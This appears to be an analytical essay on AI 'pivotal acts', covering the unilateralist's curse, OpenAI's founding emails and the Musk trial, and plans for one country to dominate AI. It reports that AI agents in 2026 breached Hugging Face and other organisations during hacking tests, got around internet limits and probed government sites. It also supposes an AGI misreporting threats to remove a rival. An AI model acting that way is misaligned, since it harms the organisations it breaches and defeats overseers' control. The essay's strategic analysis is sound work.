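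He also said that an opponent would need to show either that a unilateral act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one does not reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for an agreed act would. He expected most opponents to mean the second, and complained that Critch had not tried to show it. Another commenter thought the harms Critch described were real to some degree, but had not seen anyone calculate how the arguments balance.

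A simple version of the maths needs two quantities for each plan. Let p be the chance that a pivotal act takes place and works, and let s be the chance that humanity survives if it does not. Then

chance of survival = p + (1 − p)s.

Rivals' reactions can lower p, which Wentworth allowed for. They can also lower s, because rivals who are racing and hiding are more dangerous in every future where no pivotal act happens. Those are probably most futures, and an estimate of the act's chance of success leaves them out.

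As an invented example, suppose that a company planning to act alone has a 2% chance of success and a company seeking an agreed act has a 0.02% chance, a hundred times smaller. Suppose also that planning to act alone makes everyone else somewhat more dangerous, which lowers s.

| | s if nobody plans to act alone | s after planning to act alone | Survival, aiming for agreement | Survival, planning to act alone |
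| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopeful world | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.400 | 0.363 |
| Doomed world | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

In the hopeful world, planning to act alone is the worse choice, even though it makes a pivotal act a hundred times more likely. It adds a 2% chance of rescue but lowers the chance of survival, s, by five percentage points in the other 98% of cases. It would be worthwhile only if it lowered s by less than about 1.2 points. In the doomed world, the plan would be better even if it eliminated every other chance of survival, because a 2% chance of rescue is higher than the total chance of about 1% without it.

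So a person who accepts everything Critch wrote about trust and fear can still favour acting alone if they think almost nothing else can save the world. As with the risk of the act itself, the answer depends largely on how doomed the world is by default, but it also depends on the size of p. If the chances of success were 20% and 0.2%, the ratio would be the same, but acting alone would do better in the hopeful world, by 0.48 to about 0.40. Wentworth's "orders of magnitude" are therefore not enough without some idea of the absolute numbers. Yudkowsky did not see how any team would get into a position to act, which suggests that p is small.

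The formula favors unilateral action in two ways. It assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond that caused by planning it, although an attack on other countries' computers could start a war. It also counts every future in which humanity survives as equally good, including one in which a single company decides for decades who may build what. Someone who expects near-certain death can reasonably ignore both points, but they make the plan look worse in the hopeful world.

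A company might hope to avoid choosing between persuading governments and acting alone by planning to do both. One commenter described a group that develops safe AGI, tries to convince governments to perform the pivotal act themselves, and shuts down AI research alone only if the governments fail and the danger is spreading. The commenter saw that this could easily become the unilateral plan, since the group would decide when the governments had failed. The back-up plan would also undermine the persuasion, because ministers who knew about it would face a threat as well as a request. If they agreed, nobody could tell whether the arguments or the threat had persuaded them.

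### A norm for good actors

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, took a middle position. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was probably a bad idea. But he argued that a company that finds itself with an AI that could destroy all competing projects should conclude that AGI is very close for everyone else too, that the technology is moving fast, and that regulation has failed, since it did not stop the company. Alexander suggested spreading a norm that a good person who cares about the world and happens to get such an AI should take the opportunity.

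He did not think the norm would speed up the race, because bad people who want to seize power can do so regardless of it, and it binds only people who care about humanity's future. Good people should be equally happy for any other good person to act, so they need not race each other. He admitted that "good" and "bad" were very simplistic terms but doubted that more realistic ones would change the result much.

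The norm would avoid some of the problems that Critch described, since nobody would recruit staff for an attack or spend years preparing one. But if the norm were well known, rivals would see every company that took safety seriously as one that might disable them one day. Alexander's answer depends on companies agreeing about which of them are good. The leaders of a rival company presumably think that they are the good ones, and they would fear an attack as much as before.

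A thought experiment in the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* makes the norm look much more attractive. A company has the first AGI, which becomes enormously capable and reports that a second project is one day behind and has botched its alignment. If the company does nothing, everybody dies tomorrow, and there is no time for a treaty. It could carry out a cyberattack that stops the other AI and has no other effect. Few people would refuse to do it. But the company knows about the second project's failure and the one-day deadline only because its own AGI reported them, and an AGI that wanted to get rid of a competitor would report the same thing. The thought experiment works because it stipulates that the company's AGI is aligned, which the company would most need to check and would have no time to check.

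Alexander knew that a team might act without being sure its own AI was aligned. He saw this as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which the team weighs the risk that its AI is misaligned against the risk that somebody else's will be. He asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be systematically biased in this calculation.

### The unilateralist's curse

There is reason to expect bad decisions even from unbiased teams. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several actors can do something that affects everyone. In one example, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead. All twenty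 may have meant well and thought hard, but the most optimistic nation decides for all of them, and its estimate is likely to be too optimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues took the idea from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. In their model each of N actors wants to go ahead only if the act would do more good than harm. The act has a true value V, which nobody knows, and each actor's estimate is V plus a random error. If the errors are independent and F is their cumulative distribution, the chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead with a harmful act is

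1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten, even though each is as careful and honest as the single actor.

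Alexander's norm fits this model closely, because it tells good people to act on their own judgment when they can. The team that acted would tend to be the one that had most overestimated how well it had aligned its AI. The curse applies to AGI even though one company will get there first, because if that company declines to act, the second will face the same choice, and then the third, until one of them acts. Yudkowsky expected several other groups to catch up quickly.

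The size of the effect depends on assumptions that may not hold. If the actors' estimates were twice as accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, one actor would go wrong about 2% of the time and at least one of five about 11% of the time. The wide disagreement among people who have thought about pivotal acts for years suggests that estimates are not that accurate, though a company with an AGI might know more than anyone else and do better. The errors may also not be independent, because people who work on AI safety read the same essays and move between the same few companies. If all the actors made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrong decision would stay at 16% however many there were, and colleagues who shared the error could not catch it.

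Defenders of pivotal acts can also appeal to the unilateralist's curse. Any of several companies can decide for everybody to build AGI, and the company that goes ahead is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. This strengthens the case for stopping AGI developers, but it does not establish which single company should stop them based on its own estimate, particularly if that company is also building AGI and so has already been optimistic about the danger once.

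### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". When any one of several actors who care about the common good could act alone, each should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse if everyone did the same. They offer several ways to do this, suited to different circumstances.

An AI company that plans to shut down its rivals could first share its evidence with them and with governments and discuss it, and the most optimistic party might learn what the others had noticed. But talking takes time, the parties may not know who else can act, and people often still disagree after they have heard everything. Sometimes sharing the information is dangerous, because a company that explains why its AGI can disable all its competitors may be telling them how to do it.

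A careful actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Before acting, it should suppose that everybody else in its position has considered the same act and decided against it, and ask what the act would be worth in that case. Sensible bidders at auctions reason the same way and bid less than their first estimate. When the true value and the errors in the estimates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two actors is to act only if their own estimate is above 0.54. For four actors the threshold is 1. This remedy would work for a company that has to decide quickly and in secret, although the company needs some idea of how many others could act. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" expresses doubt that real people, who are not ideal reasoners, can often apply the remedy to choices whose value is so hard to quantify.

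The remaining approach lets people keep their own opinions but asks them not to act unilaterally on them. They can defer to existing laws and other institutions, or hold a vote and abide by it. If no vote is possible, each can try to predict how one would go. In the example with five actors and an act worth −1, a majority vote cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 58% to about 3%, since three of the five would have to make the same mistake. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, cuts it to 16%, the same as for one actor. In mid-1974, American microbiologists worried about recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) did something like this without a vote. They agreed to stop the research until they could discuss its safety together, and kept to this until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

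It's hard to say who should vote on a pivotal act. If only those able to carry it out could vote, the electorate would be a few AI companies. People who could have built AGI but stopped trying because they thought it too dangerous would have no vote, which would bias the result towards the optimists. Bostrom and colleagues notice this problem in general terms and mention the moral case for including everyone the act would affect. They also raise the opposite worry, that a participant who intends to go ahead whatever the result should perhaps not get a vote. They leave these questions open. For an act that would affect every person alive, the moral case for a wide electorate seems strong, but it would require something like an agreement between states, which Wentworth thinks is nearly impossible to get.

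Requiring everyone to agree does not solve the problem, because the curse also works in reverse. When any one actor can block a project, the most pessimistic actor decides. This can happen with treaties that every signatory must ratify and with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. In the same five-actor model, a good act with a true value of +1 would fail 58% of the time if each actor had a veto, but only about 3% of the time under a majority vote. This helps explain why an agreed pivotal act looks so unlikely to people like Wentworth, who imagines all the major governments implementing it jointly. It is also a reason to look for a decision rule between one company acting alone and unanimity.

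### The record of people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not do well if tested against history, because lone dissidents and visionaries began much of what people now recognise as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the American war in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them.

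*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this concession much further. It adds the examples of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery in the United States. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends, lawsuits and prison, and that an indiscriminate principle of conformity would slow progress further. It accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution, but holds that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor there.

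Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won his imagined vote if it had included outsiders. The curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, because other forces may have made people too reluctant to act alone, and the curse may have partly offset that reluctance.

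The heroes on these lists also differ from a company with an AGI. Ellsberg's colleagues took part in a policy that the papers discredited, so their opinion was poor evidence about the common good. In the model, everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about facts, and a commenter on the forum post thought this assumption fails for Ellsberg. It could fail for AI companies too, since a rival that opposes a pivotal act may be protecting its revenue. But it holds for the people Alexander had in mind, who are all good and all care about humanity's future. Tubman did not have to predict the fate of everyone on Earth correctly, as a company would if it melted the world's chips or disabled every rival AI.

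Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, suggests when acting alone is acceptable. He thinks the argument is correct but that society usually manages the problem without anyone having to reason perfectly. In his view, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even though the most optimistic laboratory is the most likely to do so, because later stages of testing are meant to catch such mistakes. Entrepreneurs should pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and most of them will fail without much harm to others.

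Armstrong argues that the curse matters where nobody has built these protections, as with very rare disasters, areas that governments barely regulate, and new technologies. His example is gain-of-function research on influenza. The researchers answered their critics by relying on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities, and the general value of knowledge. These suit ordinary projects but don't help people judge a small chance of catastrophe. He says future AI meets all three conditions. A pivotal act fits his description even better than AI in general, because there would be no later testing in which someone else could catch the mistake.

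A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* proposed a contract whose signatories would agree that AGI is useful and dangerous, and that once one of them has built it, the others will stop their own attempts on request. In return, the creator of the first AGI "will be nice". The first company would then need to use force only against the few that refused to cooperate, and the rest would have consented before anyone knew who would win. But nobody could enforce the promise to be nice once the first AGI existed, so other companies would have to trust its future owner before they signed. They would be unlikely to trust a company that had been planning for years to shut them down by force.

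## Distrust among AI companies: OpenAI's founding and the break-ins of 2026

Critch predicted that rivals would respond to a plan to shut them down by racing and taking more risks. No AI company has announced such a plan, so nobody has tested his prediction directly. OpenAI's early history is a fairly close parallel, because its founders started the company partly out of fear that somebody else would control AGI alone. Many of their emails are public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided most of its early money, sued it in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, combines the emails from the lawsuit with others that OpenAI published in its defence.

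### A company to rival Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering if anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and concluded that he should enter the race so that someone other than Google would develop it first. Yudkowsky starts from a similar premise but concludes that somebody has to stop everyone else. Altman added that the new project would obviously comply with all regulation and support it aggressively.

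A month later he suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". If it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. Musk agreed to everything. Five people who vote are less likely to make a rash decision than one person, but outsiders would have had no part in choosing these five and no power to remove them. Altman also wanted to hold back a letter about regulation until the project was under way.

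The fear of Google had two sources, its co-founder Larry Page and Demis Hassabis, whose lab, DeepMind, Google had bought in 2014. In testimony that Fortune (2026) reported, Musk traced OpenAI's existence to a quarrel with Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis. According to Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, a repost of an article from The Verge, Brockman recalled that Musk's first question at one dinner was whether Hassabis was evil.

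The emails contain little evidence for this fear, and they describe no plan by Hassabis to disable other labs or take control of anything. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk to warn that publishing AI research openly, as OpenAI had promised to do, could be very dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, partly agreed, telling Musk that it would make sense to be less open as AGI got closer and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". The founders therefore accepted some of Hassabis's safety advice but continued to distrust him.

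This supports Critch in one way, since a company that actually planned to shut down its rivals would presumably frighten them more than DeepMind frightened Musk. But it also suggests that giving up such a plan would reassure people less than Critch might hope, because DeepMind became frightening by being ahead and belonging to Google.

OpenAI's founders responded by racing. In 2015 Brockman had hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning instead of a single company. On the day the founders announced OpenAI, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone on the team "to try to kill it", and he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By July 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year, a cluster of 5,000 GPUs instead of its 600, and "an overwhelming hardware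 advantage".

Ambition could explain much of this, even without fear. A commenter on the compilation guessed that Musk would have found some other criticism if he hadn't had the story about Page, because people like Musk and Altman tend to believe they can do the most important job better than anyone else, and so give little thought to joining and improving somebody else's project. Another commenter thought that clearer conversation between Musk and Page might have prevented a good deal of harm, since DeepMind had no real competition before OpenAI. We can't tell from the emails how much each motive contributed. But the people in them had read the arguments about AI risk, and fear of it gave them a respectable reason to do what they may have wanted to do anyway. A plan for a unilateral act would give every ambitious rival the same reason.

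### The AGI dictatorship email

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that a nonprofit could not raise the billions of dollars they would need for computing. They and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company but could not agree on who would run it. According to OpenAI (2024), the company's published account of the quarrel, Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. His own email of 13 September is less extreme. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to perhaps sixteen members, with four appointed by him, and if all the others opposed him and his allies, he wrote, "we should probably lose".

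Brockman and Sutskever had already said that they would not accept any arrangement that gave one person absolute control of AGI. According to notes by Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, the two demanded an "ironclad" agreement to distribute power after the first two or three years. Musk replied that this was very annoying and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

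On 20 September 2017 the two of them sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". It set out an argument in several steps:

- The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".
- He said he did not want that control, but the negotiation had shown that control mattered a great deal to him, so he might keep it once the company made real progress.
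- He had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual in it.
- He feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so did they. It was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could design one that avoided this.

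This applies to any actor who asks for trust because of their good intentions. Scott Alexander's norm for good people who happen to get a decisive AI assumes that others can tell who is good and that the person will stay good. Brockman and Sutskever had worked with Musk for almost two years, admired him and wanted him as a partner, but still did not think they could judge well enough from his intentions at the time what he would do with an AGI. Outsiders would know much less about the head of a company that had just disabled its competitors than they knew about Musk.

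Sutskever and Brockman nearly didn't send the warning. The day before, they were still considering their final commitment to the deal. They admitted that they had kept quiet for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners, and that the prospect of money in two or three years had made them care less about control. They also told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgement, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

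Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever firmly committed to stay. Altman told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in the two men and needed ten days away to think. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all believed that AGI could be extremely dangerous and said they wanted it to benefit everyone, but they fell out over who would control it, years before anyone had built it.

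Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, but the team did not want to work there. He left the board in February 2018 and said that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In an email that November he hoped that Tesla had at least a "dark horse chance to keep Google honest". Distrust of Google had produced OpenAI, and the refusal to let Musk control OpenAI helped to produce another competitor, xAI, which he launched in 2023. The second link is weaker, because by then he had been gone for five years, OpenAI had become very successful, and there was a lot of money to be made. At the trial the judge remarked that Musk was creating a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

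Shortly before Musk left the board, Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down. She called it the only clearly good action she could see, and said it felt "fundamentally irresponsible" not to try. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes Musk's reply that they should talk by phone, but that he doubted he could slow Hassabis down in a meaningful way. Zilis may have meant persuasion, or hiring people away from DeepMind, and nothing suggests she meant sabotage. Still, her proposal is the closest the published emails come to a plan to hold back a rival AI developer without its agreement, and she saw it as a duty, much like the people Critch had argued with.

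### What the trial added

The case went to trial in April and May 2026. Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they believed no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", as Fortune (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he also recalled Musk talking of perhaps passing "it" to his children. Sutskever said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive". Local News Matters reports that Musk called a safety researcher a "jackass" after the researcher cautioned him at a staff meeting that a race for AGI could be unsafe.

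Each side said the other had wanted control. The jury did not decide which was right because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that he planned to appeal. The 2017 emails are better evidence than testimony given nine years later by people with billions of dollars at stake, but they too show motives only as the parties described them to each other. Lawyers on both sides chose which emails to present, and some passages are still redacted. The "Honest Thoughts" email is somewhat more credible because sending it was likely to cost Brockman and Sutskever money.

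### Promises meant to reassure

In April 2018, less than two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a Charter warning that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In 2019, when it created its profit-making arm, OpenAI repeated that it would merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing.

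This promise is nearly the reverse of a pivotal act, because the company that is behind would stop voluntarily. A leader that believed it could slow down and check its work without worrying about OpenAI. The promise also resembles the contract that a commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* proposed, although only one company made the promise.

OpenAI itself would decide whether the other project shared its values and was close to building AGI. In 2018 the most likely candidate was Google's DeepMind, and that January Musk was still warning that everyone except Google was heading for irrelevance. OpenAI's founders had recently agreed that the head of DeepMind might create a dictatorship. They seem unlikely to have handed their staff and computers over to him, so the clause probably gave the least reassurance to DeepMind, the rival that needed it most.

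The clause also conflicted with OpenAI's other reassurance, that it would spread the technology widely. Brockman told a journalist's fact checker in 2016 that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. If OpenAI had stopped and assisted, the leading project would have had more resources and one fewer rival to check it. A single careful project reduces the danger of a race but increases the danger that Sutskever described, and a promise can't fully guard against both.

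OpenAI released new principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that they no longer include the promise to step aside. Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. The 2018 Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so the promise's status is unclear. It would have constrained OpenAI only when AGI was near, and at about the time the new principles appeared, Musk was telling the court that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. Rivals who had counted on the promise would have lost it just when it mattered, and they now have a reason to discount the next such promise.

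Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, made a different kind of promise in January 2026, when it published the constitution it uses in training its AI model, Claude. The constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, tells it to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The rationale is that people who seized power in the past needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and AI could remove this check by doing their work. Claude is supposed to refuse, as those people could. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether the power is gained through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold it to account, and whether the actor is open about what it is doing.

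An order to secretly sabotage the world's other AI projects would fail all three tests, so a Claude that followed its constitution should refuse to carry out a unilateral pivotal act for Anthropic. This promise is more specific than the Charter's because it names the company that made it as a possible offender. But Anthropic wrote the constitution, trains the model and can change both. It also says the constitution doesn't fully cover some of its specialised models. Governments and competitors can't check that the model would refuse such an order. They would need inspectors with real access, which the constitution doesn't provide.

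### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 the public got a real example of AI agents breaking into computers. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it while taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

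Anthropic had similar incidents. In late July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, with the first breach in April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

No company planned these incidents, and the agents did not try to stop anyone's AI research. The incidents therefore can't show how rivals would react to a deliberate attack, which would be far larger and could not be apologised for as a mistake. They do show how much reaction a small, accidental intrusion can cause. Axios reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. At the end of September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs.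 But according to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have been its original cause.

The companies also paused some of their own work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

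Some of the response to these events ran against Critch's prediction, which suggests that rivals would become suspicious and race faster. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to pace its progress, he committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Musk endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

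The most likely reason is that an accident looks like a problem shared by all the companies. Anthropic had no reason to think OpenAI had aimed its agents at anybody, and it had the same kind of failure to explain. A company that had deliberately sent its agents into a competitor's systems could not expect an offer of matching safeguards in return. The companies also faced inquiries and bad publicity, which made cooperation look attractive. By early October, the pledges were too recent to show whether the companies would keep them once they became expensive.

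The incidents also make it harder to trust a company that says it could carry out a pivotal act that disables rivals' AI projects and nothing else. Such an act would require agents that are very good at breaking into their targets but leave every other system alone. In 2026 two leading developers could not keep their agents inside a test. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

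## One country winning the AI race and setting the terms

Wei Dai expected the nearest government to arrest any team that melted the world's chips. That problem goes away if the government itself carries out the plan. A state has an army to defend its AI project and courts that most of its citizens accept, and it can offer other countries something in return for giving up dangerous AI. Several plans therefore call for a state or an alliance to win the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) and then end the acute risk period. The winner would decide what kinds of AI everyone else may build.

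### The case for an American lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, AI will take over most AI research, so the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's and a small lead will keep growing. The leader will then apply those systems to weapons and factories until it can disable its rivals' defences with few resources and little risk to itself. This reasoning assumes that the leader can control the AI it builds.

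Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compares a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to the twenty-to-thirty-year technological lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people while killing between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, for instance by locating submarines at sea or sending millions of tiny drones to sabotage land-based missiles. He also thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if progress were fast enough.

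Much of his argument is about safety. He expects that a developer may have to slow down at some critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure it can trust its AI. A country that is two years ahead can do this, but one that is two months ahead will press on for fear of its rival. He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. He thinks arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating and building more. An agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be more like one that left both sides with no warheads, where the first to cheat could dominate the other.

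Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States and its allies to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once their victory was clear, they would offer China and other adversaries a deal. The winners would promise not to interfere in the losers' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the losers would accept safety rules and limits on who may build it. His precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build weapons, and backed the arrangement with military power.

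This is a stronger proposal than a company's plan to disable its competitors, because voters can remove an American government and a winner with a long enough lead might not have to attack anyone. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to win because they have ways to find and correct their mistakes, whereas nobody could overthrow a dictator who had superintelligence and an obedient robot police force. He doesn't claim to know what the right values are. If somebody is going to win, and the likely candidates are the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, then waiting for everyone's permission would favour the side that didn't wait.

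### Sharing the benefits

In October 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would stay ahead in AI and use it as both a stick and a carrot. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his description of the stick as "robust military superiority" and the carrot as a share in the benefits of powerful AI for a growing group of countries. To receive those benefits, a country would have to support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the programme in which the United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more of the world joined, the coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they too were better off accepting the deal.

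Aschenbrenner would hold back his offer until the race was decided. The entente would make its offer much earlier, and most of the countries hearing it have no chance of building superintelligence themselves. The offer could be very attractive to them if Amodei is right that powerful AI could cure most diseases and greatly speed up economic growth.

Amadori and colleagues note that Dario Amodei hoped democracies could make their lead last, and that this might bring about an "eternal 1991", a world in which they keep the upper hand. The phrase would sound very different to leaders in Beijing, because the Soviet Union collapsed and its Communist Party lost power in 1991.

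### Whether the losers would be consenting

People normally distinguish an offer from a threat by what happens to the person who refuses. A country is free to say no if refusing leaves it as well off as before. In Aschenbrenner's deal, a country that refused would face a state able to destroy its armed forces without serious losses. He writes that China would know "their only option is to come to the table". The winner would learn very little from such an agreement about whether China thought the rules were right, and China would have a strong reason to break them as soon as it could do so unnoticed.

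States have always made treaties from unequal positions, and many of those treaties lasted. Hurd also allows that people can come to accept an order that began in coercion. Defenders can cite both points, but the nuclear precedent gives them little support. The Baruch Plan, which Washington offered while it alone had the bomb, failed. The two rivals drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together more than twenty years later, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own. The treaty is better evidence of what two states that can hurt each other may agree on than of what a dominant state can obtain.

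The entente does better on consent, at least with countries that were never going to be contenders. A small country that joined for the medicines would be acting from self-interest, which is a more reliable motive for compliance than fear. But Buchanan and Keohane's doubt that weak states join voluntarily still applies, because the more valuable the medicines were, the more a country would lose by staying out. The coalition could reduce this pressure by sharing the most important benefits unconditionally and asking for cooperation only on dangerous AI, but it would then have fewer incentives to offer.

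Third countries would also have to trust the coalition's leader. The magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic" picture of good democracies that must stop bad autocracies, and complains that he is handing AI's power to the American military under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Whatever one thinks of the magazine's politics, some governments would have the same concern before relying on American promises.

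The two plans also undermine each other. Aschenbrenner's deal depends on a guarantee of noninterference, while the entente is meant partly to spread democracy. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a strategy of offering autocracies AI's benefits to persuade them to stop competing, then using the same technology to defeat their censorship. A Chinese official who had read both plans would have good reason to think the guarantee would not last.

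### Why a rival might attack first

Aschenbrenner recognizes that a rival might strike before the leader offers it a deal. He expects a limited period before the lead becomes permanent, and writes in *Situational Awareness* that the incentives for first strikes will initially be "tremendous". He would have the leader offer the deal partly to avoid last-ditch attempts at sabotage, but this would work only if the rival believed the offer.

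Suppose that two states each hold half of whatever they contest, such as territory, trade and the freedom to run their own affairs. One of them expects to be left with 5% once the other wins the AI race. If it goes to war now, it has a 50% chance of getting everything, and the war costs it 20% whoever wins. War is then worth

0.5 × 100% − 20% = 30%.

This is much worse than the half it holds today but six times better than what it expects if it waits. The example works even if neither state is aggressive or irrational.

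If the stronger state has the same odds and costs, war is worth 30% to it too, compared with 95% if nobody attacked. Both states would prefer to war any split that gave each of them more than 30%. Such a split is hard to agree on because the stronger state would have to honour it after winning the AI race, when nobody could force it to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon gave the standard account of it in 1995.

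Suppose the stronger state promises to leave the other its 50%, keeps its word with probability q, and otherwise leaves it 5%. Waiting is then worth 50q + 5(1 − q), which is more than 30 only if q is above about 56%. If it promised 35%, q would have to be above 83%. A dominant winner can't easily make even a 56% chance of keeping its word credible, because its advantage might last for generations and every future government would have to keep the promise too, and American policy can change a great deal after one election.

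The stronger state could make its promise more believable by giving something away in advance, such as enough chips or AI systems for the weaker state to defend itself. But it would then give up the advantage that the plan relies on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. Two states might, for example, build an AI that enforced the terms of their deal. The weaker state would have to trust that AI, though, and by assumption the stronger state would be much better at building AI and at hiding things inside it.

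### Reasons to doubt a preventive war

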